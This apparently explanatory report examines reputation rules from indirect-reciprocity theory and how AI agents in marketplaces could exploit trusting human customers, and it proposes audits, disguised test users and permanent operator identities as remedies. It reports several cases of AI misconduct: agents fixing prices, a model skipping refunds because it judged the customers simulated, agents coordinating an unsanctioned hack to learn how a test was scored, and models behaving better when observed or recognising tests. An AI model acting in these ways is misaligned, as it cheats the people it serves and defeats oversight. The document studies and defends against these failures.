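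The agents were pursuing the goal in their prompt, which set no limits on how to reach it. A real shop owner might want the profits but not an illegal cartel. The results are therefore better evidence of what models will do for someone who demands profit by any means than evidence that they prefer other AI systems to people.

The customers were simulated, and the models often knew it. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were part of the simulation. A model might behave better if it believed real people would lose money, or it might only take more care not to get caught. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it reasoned about possible punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a real shop in the company's office for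 about a month and was told to generate profits, but it had no competitors to fix prices with.

### Harm outside a cartel

Agents have also cooperated at an outsider's expense in the real world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it mainly to learn how a test was scored, and the hack was not their principal's goal. The agents were pooling their work to break into computers, not exploiting people who trusted them, so the case fails the targeting test and gives little sign of conditional cooperation.

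Shopping agents may expose people who trust AI completely to this problem. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a simulated market for studying this, where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Researchers can use it to measure how well the agents serve each side and how vulnerable they are to manipulation and bias.

*Institutional AI* also describes vertical tacit collusion, in which online platforms and sellers independently learn strategies that complement each other. For example, a platform might learn to put certain products where shopping agents tend to choose them, while the sellers of those products learn to charge more. The platform and sellers together exploit the agents' biases at the customer's expense, without having agreed to do so.

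This case comes closer to passing the targeting test than the price cartels do, because the strategies work on people who let an agent choose for them, and someone who compares the products personally could avoid much of the harm. It may still fail the reciprocity test, because each side can profit from its own strategy without rewarding or punishing the other. The platform and the sellers pursue their own profits, and the shopping agent fails the person it shops for because it is biased rather than because it sides with other AI systems.

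## Which reputation rules protect people who cooperate with everyone?

The customers who lost their refunds to a simulated vending machine could not punish the agent that ran it. If later customers had heard about this, they could have bought elsewhere, and the agent might have lost more than it saved. This is indirect reciprocity, in which third parties learn how a player treated others and respond to it. It could protect unconditional cooperators (AllC), who never retaliate. Whether it does depends on the reputation rule, which labels each player good or bad.

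### Four ways to label the same act

Most of the theory uses a one-sided donation game, in which only the donor chooses whether to help. Observers then label the donor good or bad, and the donor may never meet the recipient again. Players called discriminators help recipients labeled good and refuse those labeled bad, so a good label benefits its holder if enough players are discriminators.

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four standard rules. The table shows the label a donor receives under each.

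| Donor's action | Recipient's reputation | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The rules differ only when the recipient has a bad label. Suppose Rosa ships goods to any purchasing agent that asks and trusts it to pay, and she ships to one labeled bad for cheating another seller. Under image scoring and simple standing, Rosa keeps her good label. Under stern judging and shunning, she gets a bad label for helping a cheater. If the next agent then takes her goods without paying, it keeps its good label under stern judging, because that rule treats refusing to cooperate with a bad player as justified.

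### How often an AllC player loses its good name

Suppose 20% of recipients have a bad label, everyone sees the same labels, and no one makes mistakes. Stern judging and shunning both give a bad label to anyone who helps a bad recipient, so an AllC player, who helps everyone, gets a bad label for a fifth of its actions.

| Rule | How often AllC is bad | What happens to a player who refuses AllC |
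|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Never | Becomes bad |
| Simple standing | Never | Becomes bad |
| Stern judging | 20% of the time | Becomes bad if AllC is good at the time, and good if AllC is bad |
| Shunning | 20% of the time | Becomes bad, but would also have become bad by helping if AllC was bad at the time |

Simple standing gives the most useful protection to AllC players, who always cooperate. An agent always loses its good reputation if it refuses to cooperate with an AllC player, but not if it refuses to cooperate with a defector. Image scoring also protects AllC players, but it gives an agent the same bad reputation for refusing to cooperate with a defector as for defecting against an AllC player.

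Under stern judging, AllC players have less protection where there are more cheats. If half of all recipients were bad, an AllC player would be labelled bad half the time. Being careful about whom to help protects a person only as far as they can see other players' labels. Someone who sees half of the labels and gives everyone else the benefit of the doubt will still help half the bad recipients. If 20% of recipients are bad, that person will be labelled bad 10% of the time.

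The loss in points can be large. Suppose help gives the recipient b = 3 points and takes c = 1 point from the donor, a quarter of the players are AllD, and nearly all the rest are discriminators. Under simple standing and stern judging, 20% of players are labelled bad at any time, rather than 25%, because AllD players get a good label whenever they refuse someone bad. The table shows average scores for one turn as donor and one as recipient.

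| Player | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| AllC | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| AllD | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Under simple standing, AllC does worse than the discriminators only because it helps bad players. Under stern judging, it also receives a fifth less help than it otherwise would. Under the other two rules, a discriminator who refuses to help a bad player becomes bad too, so bad labels spread until almost everyone has one.

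The usual argument for stern judging is that AllC players help defectors survive. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, a population that uses stern judging withholds cooperation from people who don't discriminate. This helps defend against defectors by making it harder for AllC to spread by chance, but it also makes stern judging a bad rule for Rosa. If 3% of labels are mistaken and nearly everyone is a discriminator, AllC scores about 0.11 points less than a discriminator under stern judging, but only 0.03 less under simple standing.

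### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa carried out the best-known search for rules that support cooperation, publishing it in 2004 and 2006. They let the label depend on the donor's own reputation as well as on the action and the recipient's reputation. Pairing every such rule with every way of acting on the two players' reputations gave 4,096 combinations. Only eight, now called the leading eight, both kept cooperation high in the donation game and were evolutionarily stable. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list the principles they share:

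- Good players help good recipients and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Good players can refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Bad players can become good again by helping good recipients.

Simple standing (L3) and stern judging (L6) are among the leading eight. Image scoring and shunning are not, because under both rules a good player who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes bad.

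The principles leave three labels open, so there are eight rules. Two of these labels determine how an AllC player fares. The last column of the table again assumes that 20% of recipients are bad, the AllC player starts out good and nobody makes mistakes.

| Rules | Good player helps a bad recipient | Bad player helps a bad recipient | How often AllC is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Never |
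| L4, L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Never |
| L2, L5 | Bad | Good | One sixth of the time |
| L6 (stern judging), L8 | Bad | Bad | One fifth of the time |

Under L2 and L5, an AllC player is never labelled bad twice in a row, because it always regains a good label the next time it helps. Under the staying rule, a player who meets a bad recipient keeps its current label whether or not it helps.

Four of the eight rules therefore support cooperation without ever lowering the reputation of someone who helps everyone. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026), the largest search so far, suggests that this works in prisoner's dilemmas but not in every kind of game. It evaluated 1,048,576 combinations of labelling rule and strategy with shared reputations. All of the leading eight are stable throughout the prisoner's dilemmas, but in stag hunts,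 where each player does best by matching the other's choice, AllC can invade L1, L3, L4 and L7.

To see why, suppose a good player meets a bad one who is cooperating to recover its reputation. The good player would earn more by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, but more by cooperating in a stag hunt. Under these four rules, it would stay good whether it cooperated or defected. AllC always cooperates, so in the stag hunt it does better than the discriminators, who defect against bad players.

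Peña and colleagues then looked for combinations that no other strategy could invade in any of the three kinds of game they studied. They started with the 114,688 combinations in which nearly everyone is good and cooperates, assuming that players always do what they intend and observers very rarely mislabel anyone.

| Requirement, in every game studied | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Resists AllD | 12,800 |
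| Also resists AllC | 4,608 |
| Resists every other strategy | 256 |

Under all 256 rules, a good player refuses to help bad partners, and a bad player cooperates with everyone to make amends. Observers judge others by the same standard, so a good player who helps a bad one becomes bad. L2 is the only one of the leading eight among these rules. A player who always cooperates (AllC) would do slightly better under L2 than under stern judging, because bad players are supposed to help everyone under L2, and an AllC player already does.

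In this literature, a rule "resists" unconditional cooperators (AllC) if they earn less than the residents, who follow the rule. This helps keep cooperation stable, but it disadvantages the people the rule is supposed to protect. For dealings that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, Peña and colleagues give no reason to disadvantage them much, because simple standing is stable there too.

AllC players can risk their good reputation more often in groups than in pairs. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which three players decide whether to pay into a common pool. The 128 most successful combinations of rule and strategy followed the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt": a good player contributes if both partners are good and holds back if exactly one is bad. In half of these combinations, contributing with exactly one bad partner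 gives a good player a bad reputation. If 20% of players were bad, an AllC player would be in that situation 32% of the time.

### Mistakes and private opinions

Image scoring fails even without defectors if players make mistakes. Someone who means to help but forgets gets a bad reputation, the next discriminator refuses to help that person and gets a bad reputation too, and so on. If discriminators fail to help 3% of the time when they intend to, the share of players with good reputations falls by 3% each round and halves in about 23 rounds. Under simple standing and stern judging, the chain stops at the first refusal because refusing to help someone with a bad reputation is justified.

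Stern judging works much less well when people form their own opinions. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) simulated 100 players who all started as discriminators, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 3% rate of mistakes in both actions and observations. In one version, everyone received the same judgement of each act. In the other, each player saw only 1% of other players' acts and judged them privately. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with AllD players in the minority after 100 generations.

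| Rule | Shared opinions | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 75 | 72 |
| Simple standing | 100 | 77 |
| Staying | 100 | 97 |
| Stern judging | 100 | 9 |
| Shunning | 100 | 35 |

Shunning with shared opinions kept AllD out, but players helped each other only about 56% of the time, compared with 94% under simple standing and stern judging.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) explain why stern judging does so badly in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is good, Ben thinks Carl is bad, and a player they both consider good helps Carl. Under simple standing, both still consider the helper good, but under stern judging Ben now considers the helper bad, so he and Ann disagree about two people instead of one. Disagreements multiply until about half the other players consider each player good, whatever that player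 does.

At that point everyone receives help about half the time, which is worth 1.5 points when b is 3. AllD never helps, so it keeps all 1.5. A discriminator loses half a point by helping others and ends with 1, while AllC loses a whole point and ends with 0.5. Under these conditions, stern judging fails to identify defectors, and AllC gets the lowest score.

Under simple standing with private opinions, AllC can do better than the discriminators. Suppose each observer mislabels 1% of the players it judges. A discriminator will then refuse about 2% of recipients. In half of these cases, nearly everyone agrees that the recipient is bad. In the other half, only the discriminator thinks the recipient is bad, so nearly everyone else marks the discriminator down for refusing a good player. AllC never refuses anyone, so it gives help about 2% more often than a discriminator and receives it about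 1% more often. AllC therefore does better if b is more than twice c.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki derived the same limit for L1, L3, L4 and L7 when labelling mistakes are rare and players make no mistakes in their actions. Under L2 and L5, discriminators resist AllC over a wider range of benefits because they sometimes catch it helping bad players. But some disagreement about reputations spreads under these rules, and cooperation was only about 80% even when mislabelling was rare. A single entry in the rule separates the two groups, the label for a good player who helps a bad one.

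AllC can succeed without destroying cooperation. Okada and colleagues found that AllC players and discriminators could coexist under simple standing and staying, because a mixed population can keep defectors out with smaller losses than discriminators alone. Coexistence required roughly 40% of players to be discriminators under simple standing and 15% under staying. It could still break down by chance, as it did in 23 of 100 runs under simple standing. Staying is the most promising of the five rules for people like Rosa when opinions differ, because it strongly resists AllD and never marks down a good player for helping a bad one.

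A public rating removes disagreements about people's reputations. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) modelled people who could either judge others for themselves or adopt an institution's judgements. Following the institution could spread by imitation, and it raised cooperation under four reputation rules. A marketplace that published one official rating for each participant could have the same effect. Official ratings would also make stern judging workable, so the marketplace's operators would have to decide whether to mark people down for trusting someone with a bad rating.

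### How language models judge people who help cheats

A marketplace could also ask a language model to do the judging. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person (the donor) helping or refusing to help another (the recipient). Each description gave the recipient's reputation, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

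All but one of the models rated helping a good person as good and refusing one as bad. Most also rated helping a bad person as good, but their ratings of refusing one differed, which placed them between image scoring and simple standing. Larger and newer versions in most model families were closer to simple standing. An AllC player, who always cooperates, would usually keep a good reputation under these ratings. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which came close to stern judging, while Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell between image scoring and shunning. Models newer than those tested may judge differently.

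Pires and colleagues simulated populations using each rule, where helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. When everyone shared the same opinions, players cooperated about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. These results support stern judging more strongly than the simulations by Okada and colleagues, in which it did no better than simple standing. One likely reason is that Pires and colleagues ran their simulations for much longer with regular mutation, which gave AllC more chances to spread under simple standing and let defectors invade. When opinions were private, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's version of stern judging fell almost to zero.

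Instructions changed the models' judgements. When Pires and colleagues told models their goal was to maximise cooperation, all those tested moved towards image scoring. When they asked models to imagine everyone judging as they did, Gemini 1.5 Pro moved towards shunning and Llama 3.1 8B called every donor bad. Nearly all the models also judged people differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, so two equally trusting people might get different labels for the same act.

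### When a good name is worth its price

A reputation rule protects people only if agents care about the label. Geng and colleagues worked out when learning agents will start to help good recipients under image scoring. In their model, each player sees its partner's reputation with probability q and treats a partner as good if it can't see the reputation. A player who refuses to help saves c now. In the next round its partner sees the bad label with probability q and withholds b. If γ is the weight on that round, helping is better when γqb is greater than c, or:

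γq > c/b

If b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, q must exceed 0.37. If γ = 0.5, q must exceed 0.67, and if γ is below one third, even perfect visibility (q = 1) isn't enough.

Geng and colleagues simulated 100 learners with a benefit of 5, a γ of 0.999 and a 90% chance of seeing each reputation. Agents that started out always defecting learned to help good recipients, but they were required to refuse bad ones. Under image scoring, helping a bad recipient earns the same good label as helping a good one, so whenever the condition holds, an agent free to choose would do better by helping everyone. Agents would then stop distinguishing good recipients from bad ones, and would no longer have a reason to care about their own labels.

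Under simple standing, an agent that exploits AllC players by refusing to help one with a good label saves c but risks losing b in the next round. With the figures above, the agent gains by refusing if the chance that its next partner will see its bad label and act on it is below 37%. AllC players never act on labels, so if two thirds of the agent's partners are AllC, that chance can't exceed one third, and the agent gains even when every reputation is public. Simple standing can therefore protect trusting people only if enough of the agent's other partners act on labels.

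Geng and colleagues found that cooperation under the leading eight is stable when γ exceeds c/b and players nearly always see reputations. Agents that began by always defecting could reach all eight strategies, but the researchers supplied the labelling rule each time, and the agents learned only how to act under it.

### Learning to discriminate

Other researchers have found it much harder to get agents to learn from reputations. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier work by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues, agents with public labels didn't start to cooperate until the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward.

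Lin and colleagues trace the difficulty to delayed rewards. When an agent helps someone, the reward comes later and from somebody else, after observers have changed the agent's reputation. Most training methods treat the link between the help and the reward as noise, so the agent learns that helping loses it points, but not that helping also leads others to help it.

To test this, Lin and colleagues placed a single learner among agents with fixed strategies. Four established training methods failed in every test where the best action depended on reputations, because the agents they produced acted the same way whatever their partner's reputation. In one test, the learner faced a defector and an agent that cooperated more when it and its partner both had good reputations. In the results plotted for this test, learners trained with two of the standard methods ended up giving almost nothing to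 anyone.

In the reciprocity gradient, the paper's own method, the learner models the other agents from their public behaviour and uses these models to calculate how each action will affect its reputation and later rewards. In the same test, it reached 99% of the score that full cooperation would have earned. The figure fell to 79% when no pair met twice, which left reputation as the only link between meetings. Against populations using stern judging, it stayed between 93% and 95% as the number of agents grew from 5 to 30.

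All the methods succeeded when one action was best against everyone, as in populations of AllC players, where the best reply is to give nothing. Ordinary training can therefore teach an agent to exploit AllC players much more easily than it can teach the agent to tell good partners from bad.

A better learning method doesn't guarantee that an agent will treat its partners better either. When Lin and colleagues tried their method in the prisoner's dilemma against two opponents that used stern judging, the agent learned to respond to reputations, but it also learned to defect against partners in good standing for the 5-point payoff.

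## What must a reputation system record to protect human users?

Under simple standing, an agent gets a bad label for refusing to help an unconditional cooperator (AllC) in good standing, but only if somebody records the refusal. With the figures used before (a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and a weight of 0.9 on the next round), an agent gains by refusing if fewer than 37% of refusals are recorded, even when every partner acts on the labels it sees.

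Now suppose the record includes every refusal of another agent but only one in ten refusals of a person. Refusing either one saves the agent 1 point now. Refusing another agent loses it 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, points in the next round, while refusing a person loses it 0.27 on average. An agent that only maximizes its points will cooperate with other agents and exploit people, even though the reputation rule treats both alike and nobody trained the agent to favor other agents.

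### When only agents post ratings

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) tested whether gossip could make self-interested language models help each other. Nine agents played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. No pair met twice, so an agent could gain from helping only if others heard about it. The researchers prompted every agent to care only about its own long-run score. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors could read all the messages.

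The table shows how often donors helped when told in the prompt that the game would continue indefinitely. The researchers classify the first four as reasoning models.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
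| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip stopped working for the reasoning models when they knew which round would be the last, but otherwise it was fairly robust. Agents gave less and less help to a player who always defected. When two defectors praised each other and spread false accusations, the honest agents still outscored them with most models. Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or 0, unless the agents knew which number meant good. Several models did worse even when they knew.

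Every recipient in these games could post, so the study didn't test how agents would treat a victim outside the gossip network. The games without gossip come closest, and in those the reasoning models never helped anyone. Zhu and colleagues also proved that self-interested players have no reason to help in these games. Only the recipient learns what the donor did, and the two never meet again, so a donor who helps loses a point and gains nothing later. An agent dealing with a person who can't post is in the same position, even if the agents around it gossip. This is an inference from a proof and a laboratory game, and a model instructed to care about customers might help them anyway.

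People who can post reports may choose not to. In the proof, recipients report honestly because they gain nothing by lying. But they also gain nothing by reporting, so a self-interested recipient would stay silent if writing a report took any effort. Real users may also fear retaliation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller or buyer deserved it, apparently because they worried about getting the same in return.

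### Harm that nobody notices

People respond to how a machine treats others when they can see it. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 116 children aged 8 to 10 watched a robot play a game with another child, whom the researchers had privately told to cooperate. Each child then played with the robot. A child who cooperated risked three LEGO bricks to win two more if the robot also cooperated. Of the children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who had seen it defect.

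The researchers then simulated a robot that learned from children who behaved this way. Using two of three simple learning methods, the robot reliably learned to cooperate, while the third method needed a larger reward for mutual cooperation. In this game, though, the robot had little reason to exploit anyone. It kept three bricks if it defected and got five if both players cooperated, so cooperating was better as long as at least 60% of the children cooperated in return.

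A prisoner's dilemma would give the robot more reason to cheat. If children still cooperated at the same rates, a robot that always cooperated would average 2.43 points a game, and one that always defected would average 2.44. A robot that alternated would average 2.66, because each child had seen only its latest move, so it could build a good reputation in one game and exploit it in the next. A reputation system therefore has to record more than an agent's most recent interaction.

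The children could see whether the robot had cooperated, but a customer who never learns that an agent ignored a cheaper flight has nothing to report. The customer could check, but that takes effort. Bashir and colleagues model a compromise in which a trusting user checks less often after a few safe rounds. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this user checks 4.75 times on average instead of ten. In their simulations, more users adopted AI when they could use strategies like this.

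Users could also rely on someone else to check. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models two kinds of media that advise users whether to adopt a developer's product. One kind investigates developers and passes the cost on to users, while the other makes recommendations at random.

Paying for an investigation may not be worthwhile for an individual user. Suppose a user loses 0.8 points by using an unsafe product, as in the main example by Bashir and colleagues, and the investigators are always right. If one developer in ten is unsafe, the investigators' advice saves the user an average of 0.08 points per product, so no user should pay more than that. As developers become safer, the advice is worth less, and users stop paying for it just as they stop checking for themselves. The advice is worth nothing if the user has no other product to choose and an unsafe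 one is still better than none.

A regulator could investigate on everyone's behalf, but it needs a reason to do the job well. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations that all adapt, and considers two ways to provide that reason:

- Governments reward regulators that do a good job. This produced some trustworthy development and user trust if the AI was not too risky for users.
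- Users trust AI only when regulators are effective. This led to effective regulation and trustworthy AI, provided that regulating did not cost too much.

The second solution requires users to know how well regulators are doing. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) notes that earlier work hadn't explained how users would learn this, and adds commentators to the model as a fourth population. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the users, developers and regulators, and compares games where the regulators' reputations are public with games where they aren't.

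In these models, people who trust every developer can benefit from other users' caution, because a developer's product is either safe or unsafe for everyone. But an AI agent can treat each customer differently. If it can tell which customers check on it, it can serve them well, collect good reports from them, and cheat the rest.

### Reputations that belong to groups

An agent can keep a good label even when everyone sees it harm someone. Under both simple standing and stern judging, an agent isn't penalized for refusing to help a recipient labelled bad, so if people as a group are labelled bad, it can refuse to help them and keep its good label.

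Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, studied this problem mathematically. In his model, players know the personal reputation of everyone in their own group but judge all members of another group by a single label. Three reputation rules operate at once:

- Insiders judge how a member treats other insiders.
- Insiders judge how a member treats outsiders.
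- Outsiders judge the member's whole group by how that member treats outsiders.

Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of these rules and the ways players could act on them. The stable combinations with full cooperation inside each group fell into three types. The table shows the average score for one turn as donor and one as recipient, when the benefit is 3, the cost is 1 and half of all meetings are within a group.

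| Outcome | How often players help outsiders | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Always | 2 |
| Partial favouritism | Half the time | 1.5 |
| Complete favouritism | Never | 1 |

Complete favouritism lasts because insiders give a member a bad label for refusing to help a good insider, but not for refusing to help an outsider. Two groups can also get stuck with bad opinions of each other. Each gives the other a bad label for refusing to help outsiders, and each considers it right to refuse a group with a bad label, so nobody has a reason to start helping the other group.

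If the groups were AI agents and people, a person who had always dealt honestly would still get no help in this situation, because agents would judge them only by the label for people in general. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012), a later paper on the same problem, identifies sharing information within groups as another cause of favouritism. This suggests that giving agents and people separate places to share ratings could make favouritism worse.

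In Masuda's model, complete favouritism was no longer stable when insiders used the same rule to judge how a member treated insiders and outsiders. When all three rules had to be the same, only full cooperation remained stable, under either simple standing or stern judging. The model shows which outcomes would last, but not how likely groups are to reach them.

Using a language model to assign the ratings could reintroduce group labels. Many of the larger, newer models tested by Pires and colleagues gave good ratings to donors who refused to help a bad recipient. If a marketplace listed human customers as having a bad reputation, such a model would probably not mark down agents that refused to help them. Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to image scoring, so it would be more likely to mark those agents down. Even a good reputation didn't always protect the recipient, because GPT-4o sometimes gave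 good ratings to donors who had refused to help good people.

Instructions could make a model judge stricter about refusals. When Pires and colleagues asked models to consider whether their ratings rewarded cooperation and discouraged defection, the models approved of fewer refusals. But a stricter judge also makes it riskier for an agent to refuse a real cheat. A marketplace could avoid this risk by giving the judge each customer's own record and no information about the group.

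### Starting again under a new name

A bad label does not deter an agent that can drop it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, a lone defector gets 2, a lone cooperator loses 1, and two defectors get 0. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name.

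If players have to keep their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, so no one gains by cheating. If players can change their names freely, a player can cheat, gain a point and come back as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

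The alternative is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by expecting them to cooperate even though established players sometimes defect against them. When that happens, the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, which discourages players from starting again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time to deter cheating, and the average score falls from 1 to about 0.95. If a quarter leave each round, it falls to about 0.86. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

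Similarly, a seller on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately.

If a marketplace required these dues from everyone, they would fall heavily on ordinary people, because someone who shops there once a year would always be a newcomer, while an agent that trades all day would soon be established. Imposing dues also means defecting against someone who cooperates, so a system that used them to stop cheats from returning would itself exploit trusting people. To avoid this, a marketplace could require dues only from agents that sell things or handle other people's money.

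Entry fees are simpler, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest players with less money. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have a trusted organisation issue each person one permanent identifier per marketplace. Encryption lets the organisation certify the identifier without learning which one the person uses. Other players would distrust anyone without such an identifier, so everyone would have a reason to use one, and cooperation would be nearly complete.

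AI agents need a stricter version of this limit because a firm can make as many copies of an agent as it likes. If the limit were one identifier per agent, the firm could replace any copy that got a bad reputation. The limit has to apply to the person or firm responsible for the agents.

### What a public agent registry records

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or payment address and connect the agent to its operator, its model or software version, the tasks it is allowed to perform and evidence of its past behaviour. The best-known protocols for connecting agents don't provide all this. As Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol helps agents find and message each other, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them to tools, but both leave trust to the applications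 that use them.

ERC-8004, a standard introduced in January 2026, tries to fill that gap. It uses public registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. The standard has three registries:

- The identity registry records an agent's owner and payment address, with a link to a description of its services.
- The reputation registry records a score, two optional tags saying what the score measures, and the address that gave it. A linked file can add details such as proof of payment.
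- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong and colleagues examined more than 170,000 registrations and 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The validation registry was not yet operating on any of the three. The table shows some of their findings from the other two registries.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
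| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a coordinated group of fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

An agent's owner can't rate it directly, but anyone can create new addresses and rate it from those without having dealt with it. The median cost of faking feedback ranged from about a quarter of a cent to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. Scores also have no fixed scale, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent's average, 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, to zero.

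The registries do little about the failures described above. Leaving feedback requires a blockchain address, which many customers don't have. Common tags record things like whether an agent is online and how quickly it responds, but no standard tag records whether it cheated a customer. An operator with a bad reputation can register again from a new address. An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a dishonest operator could buy one that already has good ratings.

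### Which remedy repairs which failure

The table matches possible remedies to the failures they address.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identity for each operator | Cheats returning under new names | Harm that never reaches the record |
| User reports alongside agents' ratings | Ratings that reflect only agents' opinions | Harm users don't notice, and fake reports |
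| Personal records and one rule for everyone | Bad labels for whole groups | Missing or false records |
| Random audits of outcomes | Harm users can't see | Cases where auditors can't tell what a fair outcome was |
| Test users who seem fully trusting | Worse treatment of people who don't check | Agents that recognise the test |

A reputation system needs to score reports from human users separately from reports by other agents. Suppose an agent deals fairly with 900 other agents and cheats 100 people, but only ten of those people notice and complain. If the marketplace combines all the ratings and counts silence as approval, the agent's score is 99%. Its score among people alone is 90%, which is still far too high but gives customers more warning. Requiring proof of purchase would make fake reports more expensive, though a seller could still buy from itself.

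Audits can find the other 90 cases. An auditor could repeat a sample of flight searches at the time of booking and compare the results with what each agent bought. If auditors check a random 1% of an agent's dealings, they have about a 63% chance of catching it at least once if it cheats 100 times, and about a 95% chance if it cheats 300 times. To deter a single act of cheating, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain, because the agent will get away with it 99 times in 100. ERC-8004's validation registry could hold the audit results once it is operating.

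Random audits can still miss an agent that cheats only a small group of trusting people. Test users can look for this by working in pairs. Both would ask for the same thing, but one would question the agent's choices while the other accepted them all. If the agent cheats one trusting customer in ten, 30 trusting testers have about a 96% chance of finding at least one case. Comparing their results with their partners' would help show whether the agent was singling out trusting people or cheating everyone.

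The trusting testers should stay with the agent after a bad result, because some trained strategies exploit unconditional cooperators only after an accidental defection. A tester who left after the first bad result would miss any exploitation that followed. The testers also have to pass for real users, because an agent that recognised a tester could behave well until the test was over. In the vending-machine simulations, models often knew that their customers weren't real.

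A related test could show how much a model's good behaviour depends on being observed. Jung and colleagues designed a single-round game in which they tell a model either that its choice will be public and affect its reputation, or that its choice will be anonymous and unrecorded. If a model cooperates much more when its choice is public, its ratings from public dealings are weak evidence of how it treats a customer who cannot report it.

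A reputation system must include results from audits and test users in the record that an agent's future partners check, under an identity the agent's operator can't replace. If auditors tell only the developer, other agents will keep cooperating with an agent that cheats users, and it will lose none of the business its reputation brings.
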